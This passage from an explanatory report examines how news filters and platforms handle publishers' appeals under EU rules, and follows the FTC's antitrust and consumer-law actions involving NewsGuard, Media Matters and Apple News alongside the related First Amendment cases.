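A decision in the user's favour often changes nothing. Platforms don't consistently tell the centre whether they have followed its decisions. In more than 1,000 disputes that three civil society groups brought over content left online, the centre disagreed with the platforms 68% of the time, but it knew of only a handful of decisions that the platforms had carried out. It says frustrated users write to it every week, mostly because of default decisions, in which they win without anyone judging their case.

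YouTube sent the centre no content in the first reporting period, so the centre decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. The two have since agreed on how to share data, and YouTube has sent its first cases.

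The other problem is speed, as the centre took 65 days on average. Complaining was still worthwhile for a Czech photographer, whose picture Facebook restored about three months later, but a report on the council's road contract would be old news by then. Most of a report's readers come in the first days, so the 24 hours' notice under the Media Freedom Act is probably worth more to a newspaper than a good chance of winning two months later.

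The centre also judges whether a platform followed its own policies, including any human rights standards that the platform applies to them. If Facebook had a policy of demoting angry writing and the Ledger's reporter had written angrily, the Ledger would probably lose, however important the story. Such an appeal can correct a company's mistakes in applying its standard, but the company still sets the standard.

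### Making a correction last

Each of the centre's decisions covers a single dispute and makes no general observations about a platform's policies. A decision can still stop a mistake from continuing to count against a user. When TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, the centre found that the post was not hateful and recommended restoring it and removing the "strike" from the account. TikTok did both, but this doesn't prevent its software from making the same mistake about someone else.

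A news app that restores the Ledger's report has a similar choice. It would do better to treat the complaint as evidence of a type of error than to exempt the Ledger from the subjectivity classifier or just add the corrected label to the training data. An exemption would mean trusting the outlet without fixing the error for other papers that quote angry residents, and one label among 10,000 will hardly change the classifier. The app could instead look through recent exclusions for other reports with long quotations and keep those articles as a test that every new version of the filter must pass.

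Companies should also be careful about learning only from appeals. National newspapers have staff who can monitor apps and write complaints, while the Ledger has two reporters. If a company retrains its filter on successful appeals alone, the filter will improve most for publishers that complain most. An audit's random samples don't have this bias, because they include articles whose publishers never noticed they were missing.

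### The case against a duty to answer

Companies object that answering complaints is expensive. Suppose an app takes in 60,000 articles a day, about as many as Ground News, and excludes half of them. If publishers contest 1% of the exclusions and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews take 50 hours a day, which requires more than six full-time reviewers. Patrick Meenan, who runs his news page alone, could not review nearly that many complaints.

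Outside review costs money too. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Appeals Centre Europe planned to fund itself by charging social media companies a fee for each case. Under Article 21, a user who loses normally doesn't have to reimburse the platform, so a company may pay to defend a decision that was right.

Cost is mainly an argument against having people review every complaint. Showing publishers and readers which articles the filter excluded, along with their scores, would cost very little. A company that can afford only a few human reviews could reserve them for reports that no other outlet has covered.

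#### Bad publishers

Explaining a decision also helps bad publishers. If an app tells a clickbait site that question marks lowered its score, the site can remove them and still withhold the facts. Steven Brill, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, has a good answer for his own system. He said publishers who improved their scores had "gamed" it, but that this was "a feature, not a bug", because NewsGuard wants them to disclose their owners and correct their errors.

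His answer works only if the thing measured is worth having in itself. Readers benefit when a site names its owner, but not when it drops a question mark from a headline. A company can reduce the problem by giving reasons in terms of its standard ("the headline leaves out who won") instead of the features its classifier counts. This is hard to do honestly if the classifier doesn't test for that. The company then can't explain its decision even to a publisher that acted in good faith, which is a worse problem than gaming.

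The EU rules contain some protection against abuse. A platform does not have to explain its decisions about deceptive high-volume commercial content, and it can refuse to engage with a dispute body if another one has already resolved the case. Under the Media Freedom Act, fact-checkers can warn a platform about publishers whose declarations look false, and the Commission recommends that the platform then check with the regulator or press council.

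#### An editor's freedom

Editors object more strongly that nobody should have to justify leaving something out. A newspaper editor turns down many stories a day without writing to the people who offered them. If every refusal needed a reason that an outsider could review, editors might run weak stories to avoid disputes, and officials would have a new way to pressure them. An aggregator can claim the same freedom, and it doesn't obviously lose that freedom by using software.

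The objection is most convincing when an app picks ten stories out of thousands. Most of the others have nothing wrong with them, and the only honest reason for leaving them out would be that the editor preferred the ten. The objection is weaker when an app promises to remove junk and then removes the Ledger's report, because the app has falsely called the report junk. Without asking for a place among the top ten, the Ledger can reasonably ask the company to check whether the paper's reporter wrote the angry words.

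## What governments may do about private quality ratings

Editors fear that officials could use a duty to explain exclusions to pressure them, and recent American events give them some reason for this fear. The EU mainly regulates procedure, for example by giving publishers the right to be given reasons and to complain. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has restricted who may use news outlet ratings from NewsGuard, a private firm. NewsGuard is suing the FTC.

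### What the First Amendment protects

The US First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech, but it doesn't stop private companies from preferring some speech to other speech. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws from Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The majority wrote that a platform makes an expressive choice when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own rules, much as a newspaper editor does. The government can't override that choice just to get the mix of views it prefers. NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes the majority's statement that it is not for the state to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression".

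The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for fuller review without striking down either law. It left open how much protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any person has made an expressive choice when a company tells a language model to remove "hateful" content and the model determines what that means. Her question suggests that a news filter with a written standard has a clearer claim to protection than one whose owner can't state its standard.

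In 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed a defamation suit against NewsGuard by Consortium News, a left-leaning site that NewsGuard had given a low score. The court held that NewsGuard's ratings were protected editorial opinion.

Protected speakers must still obey competition law, which the Supreme Court applied to the Associated Press in 1945. If ten competing advertising agencies read NewsGuard's ratings and each independently decides to avoid a low-rated site, their decisions are lawful. If they agree with one another to avoid the site, the agreement may be an illegal boycott under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, even if the ratings are honest. The site could lose the same amount of money either way, so its losses don't prove that anyone broke the law. Consumer law also prohibits companies from deceiving customers about how they choose news.

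### From Newsmax's complaints to the appeals court

Newsmax, a conservative cable network and website with a very low NewsGuard score, began accusing NewsGuard of bias in 2022. NewsGuard says Newsmax then lobbied Congress and regulators to act, and points out that Newsmax competes for advertising with higher-rated conservative outlets such as Fox News. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote on X that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media, possibly in violation of antitrust law. President Trump made him FTC chairman in January 2025.

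On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. The 31-part demand covered the firm's methods, customers, finances and communications, going back to its founding in 2018. NewsGuard handed over 41,183 pages.

Meanwhile the FTC was reviewing a merger between Omnicom and Interpublic (IPG), two of the world's largest buyers of advertising space. In June it proposed to approve the merger if Omnicom made no agreements to steer advertising based on publishers' "political or ideological viewpoints". Newsmax objected that Omnicom could still use NewsGuard, which it mentioned more than a dozen times in a 14-page letter to the FTC. The FTC's final order, issued in September, widened the definition of such viewpoints to include opinions on whether news reports are true and whether a publisher follows journalistic standards. NewsGuard sells opinions of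 this kind, though the order doesn't name it.

NewsGuard sued on 6 February 2026 and asked a federal court in Washington to block both the demand and the merger condition. In April the FTC took action against three more large advertising groups, Dentsu, Publicis and WPP. The FTC (2026) said it aimed to stop "collusion between the nation's largest advertising agencies". Eight states joined the FTC, according to Techdirt's *Oh Look, The MAGA FTC Built The Censorship Industrial Complex* (2026), a commentary hostile to the agency.

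MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* reports that, under their settlements, the three groups may not consider a publisher's political or ideological viewpoints when they buy ad space, unless a client directs them to. The settlements also restrict their use of journalistic standards "established or set by a third party". Two days after announcing the action, the FTC withdrew its demand for information from NewsGuard, telling the court that the settlements had resolved the issues behind the demand.

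NewsGuard still wanted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would suspend the merger condition during the lawsuit. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused. According to a NewsGuard lawyer quoted in U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* (2026), her reason was that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, meaning damage that a later victory couldn't undo. NewsGuard may ask again, and the refusal doesn't settle whether the FTC violated the First Amendment.

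NewsGuard appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the case on 6 October 2026. The judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court had apparently not ruled by 5 December.

### The government's case

Ferguson gives the fullest official defence in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, the March 2026 decision that rejected NewsGuard's request to cancel the demand. He says the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had agreed to use shared lists of publishers that were not "brand safe", or fit to carry a company's advertisements. A website can survive one agency's low opinion if rival agencies still buy its space, but it has no other agency to sell to if they all act together.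 The Omnicom merger also left fewer large agencies.

NewsGuard answers that it has less than 0.1% of the market for brand-safety tools, but Ferguson's theory doesn't depend on its market share. He argues that an outside firm isn't allowed to help competitors organise a boycott, and even a tiny firm can supply the list they use.

Ferguson argues that the FTC would have sent NewsGuard its demand whatever it thought of the company's ratings. He points out that 17 of the investigation's demands were still outstanding in March, including some to advertising agencies and trade associations, and that the other recipients hadn't published NewsGuard's ratings. He describes his earlier remarks as ordinary statements about enforcement priorities.

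He also denies that the demand silenced anyone. NewsGuard would face no penalty unless a court ordered it to comply, and it didn't say that it had changed its ratings or reporting in the nine months since the demand arrived. Any company under investigation has legal bills. Several appeals courts have doubted that an investigation alone can be unconstitutional retaliation, and one has held that it can't.

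Ferguson says the FTC reworded the merger condition because commenters had warned that the first version might not prevent collusion. NewsGuard says only Newsmax and groups it funds had asked for such a change, but Ferguson also cites a comment from the British broadcaster GB News. The condition covers every firm that offers such ratings, not just NewsGuard.

The antitrust case is coherent if the agencies did agree among themselves, but they settled, so no court has tested the evidence of an agreement. Ferguson was also ruling on a complaint about his own motives.

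### NewsGuard's case

To prove retaliation, NewsGuard must show that the First Amendment protects what it did, that the FTC's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response. It relies heavily on Ferguson's statements, such as his April 2025 remark that regulators can investigate and "cost you a lot of money", so the easiest course is to do what they say. NewsGuard reads this as a plan, but the FTC replied in court that NewsGuard had mischaracterised his remarks (Foretek, 2026, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*).

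The wording of the merger condition is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how one reads a speech. The first version concerned political viewpoints, which NewsGuard says it doesn't rate. After Newsmax objected, the FTC redefined political viewpoints to include judgments about whether a site publishes false stories. An illegal boycott is harmful because competitors agree to it, whether they object to a site's politics or its accuracy. But the condition applies even if Omnicom acts alone and cares only about accuracy. The FTC could answer that secret agreements are hard to prove and that taking away the shared list is a practical way to prevent them. That argument would justify a ban on coordinated use more easily than a ban on one agency's use.

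NewsGuard denies that its ratings are biased against conservatives, but says that the FTC's actions would be unconstitutional even if they were. The main legal disagreement is over whether the dispute is about political balance or an agreement between competing buyers. Moody v. NetChoice strongly favours NewsGuard if it is about political balance, but the FTC has every right to investigate such an agreement. Neither conclusion depends on whether the ratings are fair.

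NewsGuard overstates its case in places. It says that FTC staff simply repeated their most intrusive demands in January 2026. But according to Ferguson's order, the staff accepted in their letter that NewsGuard had satisfied all but five of the 31 parts, and they narrowed four of those five. NewsGuard also calls the merger condition a blacklist. But the April settlements, which the FTC told the court were "materially identical" to that condition, let a client ask for such ratings. If Omnicom's clients can do the same, the condition changes the default without banning the ratings outright.

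A default can still matter a great deal. The average automated advertising campaign runs on 44,000 websites, according to a trade study that NewsGuard cites, so clients leave most choices to their agency. Many will never think to ask for a rating that the agency doesn't offer.

NewsGuard's measurable losses so far are financial. By February its legal costs had approached 30% of its revenue from brand-safety services, and one long-standing client had said it would not renew, citing "recent developments". The firm still publishes its ratings, which helps explain why the judges asked so much about harm.

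### The Media Matters rulings

Media Matters for America, a left-wing watchdog group, did better against the same investigation. In November 2023 it reported that companies' advertisements were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Elon Musk, X's owner, sued it, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded its records. Federal judges in Washington blocked both states' demands. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld the order against Texas, calling Media Matters the target of "a government campaign of retaliation".

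The FTC sent Media Matters a demand on the same day it sent one to NewsGuard. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand to Media Matters, finding that the group was likely to prove that the FTC had acted with "retaliatory animus" (MediaPost's *FTC Media Matters Probe Likely Violates 1st Amendment, Judge Says*). Two months later the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to keep her order in force during the FTC's appeal. The majority stressed the case's "unique and (thus far) undisputed facts" (MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*). Judge Justin Walker dissented, saying Ferguson's comments were what the public should expect from an official who enforces the law.

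The appeals court never decided whether Sooknanan was right. It heard arguments on 13 April 2026, and a week later the FTC moved to dismiss its own appeal, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. The two sides settled on 4 May. *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non-Profit "Media Matters For America"* (Bensur, 2026) reports that the FTC withdrew its demand and promised not to issue a comparable one. The FTC had also withdrawn its demand to another rater, the Global Disinformation Index.

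NewsGuard can cite the Media Matters rulings, but the facts differ. Media Matters could point to one article that had angered Musk and several officials. NewsGuard publishes ratings constantly, and Ferguson argues that it can't name any particular piece of speech that prompted the demand. If this argument succeeded, a firm that publishes constantly would find retaliation harder to prove than one that published a single exposé, which seems odd. NewsGuard's remaining claim also concerns a merger condition, which Media Matters never faced.

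Other judges have since been receptive to retaliation claims against the FTC. In May 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg paused its investigations of two medical groups that support gender-affirming care, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026). By August, Reuters had counted 75 rulings against the second Trump administration in 93 First Amendment cases, according to Reason's *ABC's victory is the latest in a long line of judicial rebukes* (2026). Those cases involve very different disputes, though, so the count is weak evidence of NewsGuard's chances.

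### The FTC's letter to Apple

The FTC has turned its attention from advertising to how Apple News selects articles. In February 2026, FTC Chair Ferguson sent Apple a warning letter that relied on the Media Research Center's counts of outlets and used consumer law instead of antitrust law. He wrote that promoting or suppressing articles for their political viewpoint may be illegal if it is "inconsistent with Apple's terms of service or the reasonable expectations of consumers" (MediaPost's *FTC Chair Warns Apple Over News Curation*).

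The part about terms of service is reasonable, because an app that promises to choose stories without regard to politics and secretly does the opposite deceives its users. Ferguson conceded that the First Amendment protects technology companies' speech, but wrote that it has never covered "material misrepresentations made to consumers", according to Fox News. To win such a case, the FTC would need more than a count of outlets. It would have to identify a promise and prove that Apple broke it.

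"Reasonable expectations" is a much looser test. Some readers expect equal space for left and right, while others expect the most reliable outlets to dominate. An agency that decides which expectation is reasonable comes close to deciding the right balance of news, which Moody v. NetChoice forbids. Ferguson said the FTC is not the "speech police" and asked Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, in a letter to review the feed and take corrective action, according to Fortune's *Trump's FTC chief says he's not the 'speech police'* (2026). The letter didn't order Apple to change anything, but a company may find it cheaper to add a few conservative stories than to fight an investigation.

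For smaller filters, the more realistic risk is their marketing. For example, a regulator could check Otherweb's promise that "there are no black boxes" without judging which articles the app should exclude.

### What the outcomes would mean for a news filter

The Omnicom condition and the April settlements bind advertising agencies, not news apps. An app can still license NewsGuard's scores and exclude every outlet that scores below 60. It should make that decision alone, because competing apps that agreed on a common cut-off could face the same antitrust suspicion as the agencies.

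If the D.C. Circuit rules against NewsGuard only because it hasn't shown irreparable harm, the merger condition will stay in force while the lawsuit continues. An app could keep using the ratings, but NewsGuard would have less advertising revenue to pay the analysts who produce them. NewsGuard might raise its prices or review sites less often. An app that relied on outdated scores would keep excluding publishers that had since improved.

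If NewsGuard wins only because the judges find that Ferguson acted out of hostility to its ratings, a later commission that showed no such hostility could try a similar condition. A broader ruling that the government may not forbid the use of ratings because they assess accuracy would protect news apps much better. Either way, the settlements with Dentsu, Publicis and WPP would probably stand until somebody challenged them separately.

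The courts could also eventually uphold the condition itself. The FTC might then ask for the same terms when a technology company with a news app needs merger approval. If those terms covered only standards set by a third party, as one part of the April settlements does, the company could drop NewsGuard and have its own language model judge outlets. The model would probably reject most of the outlets that NewsGuard rates unreliable and some that NewsGuard accepts. Publishers would lose NewsGuard's nine published criteria and the chance to comment before a failing score appears, and the FTC would find the model's standard harder to examine than NewsGuard's.
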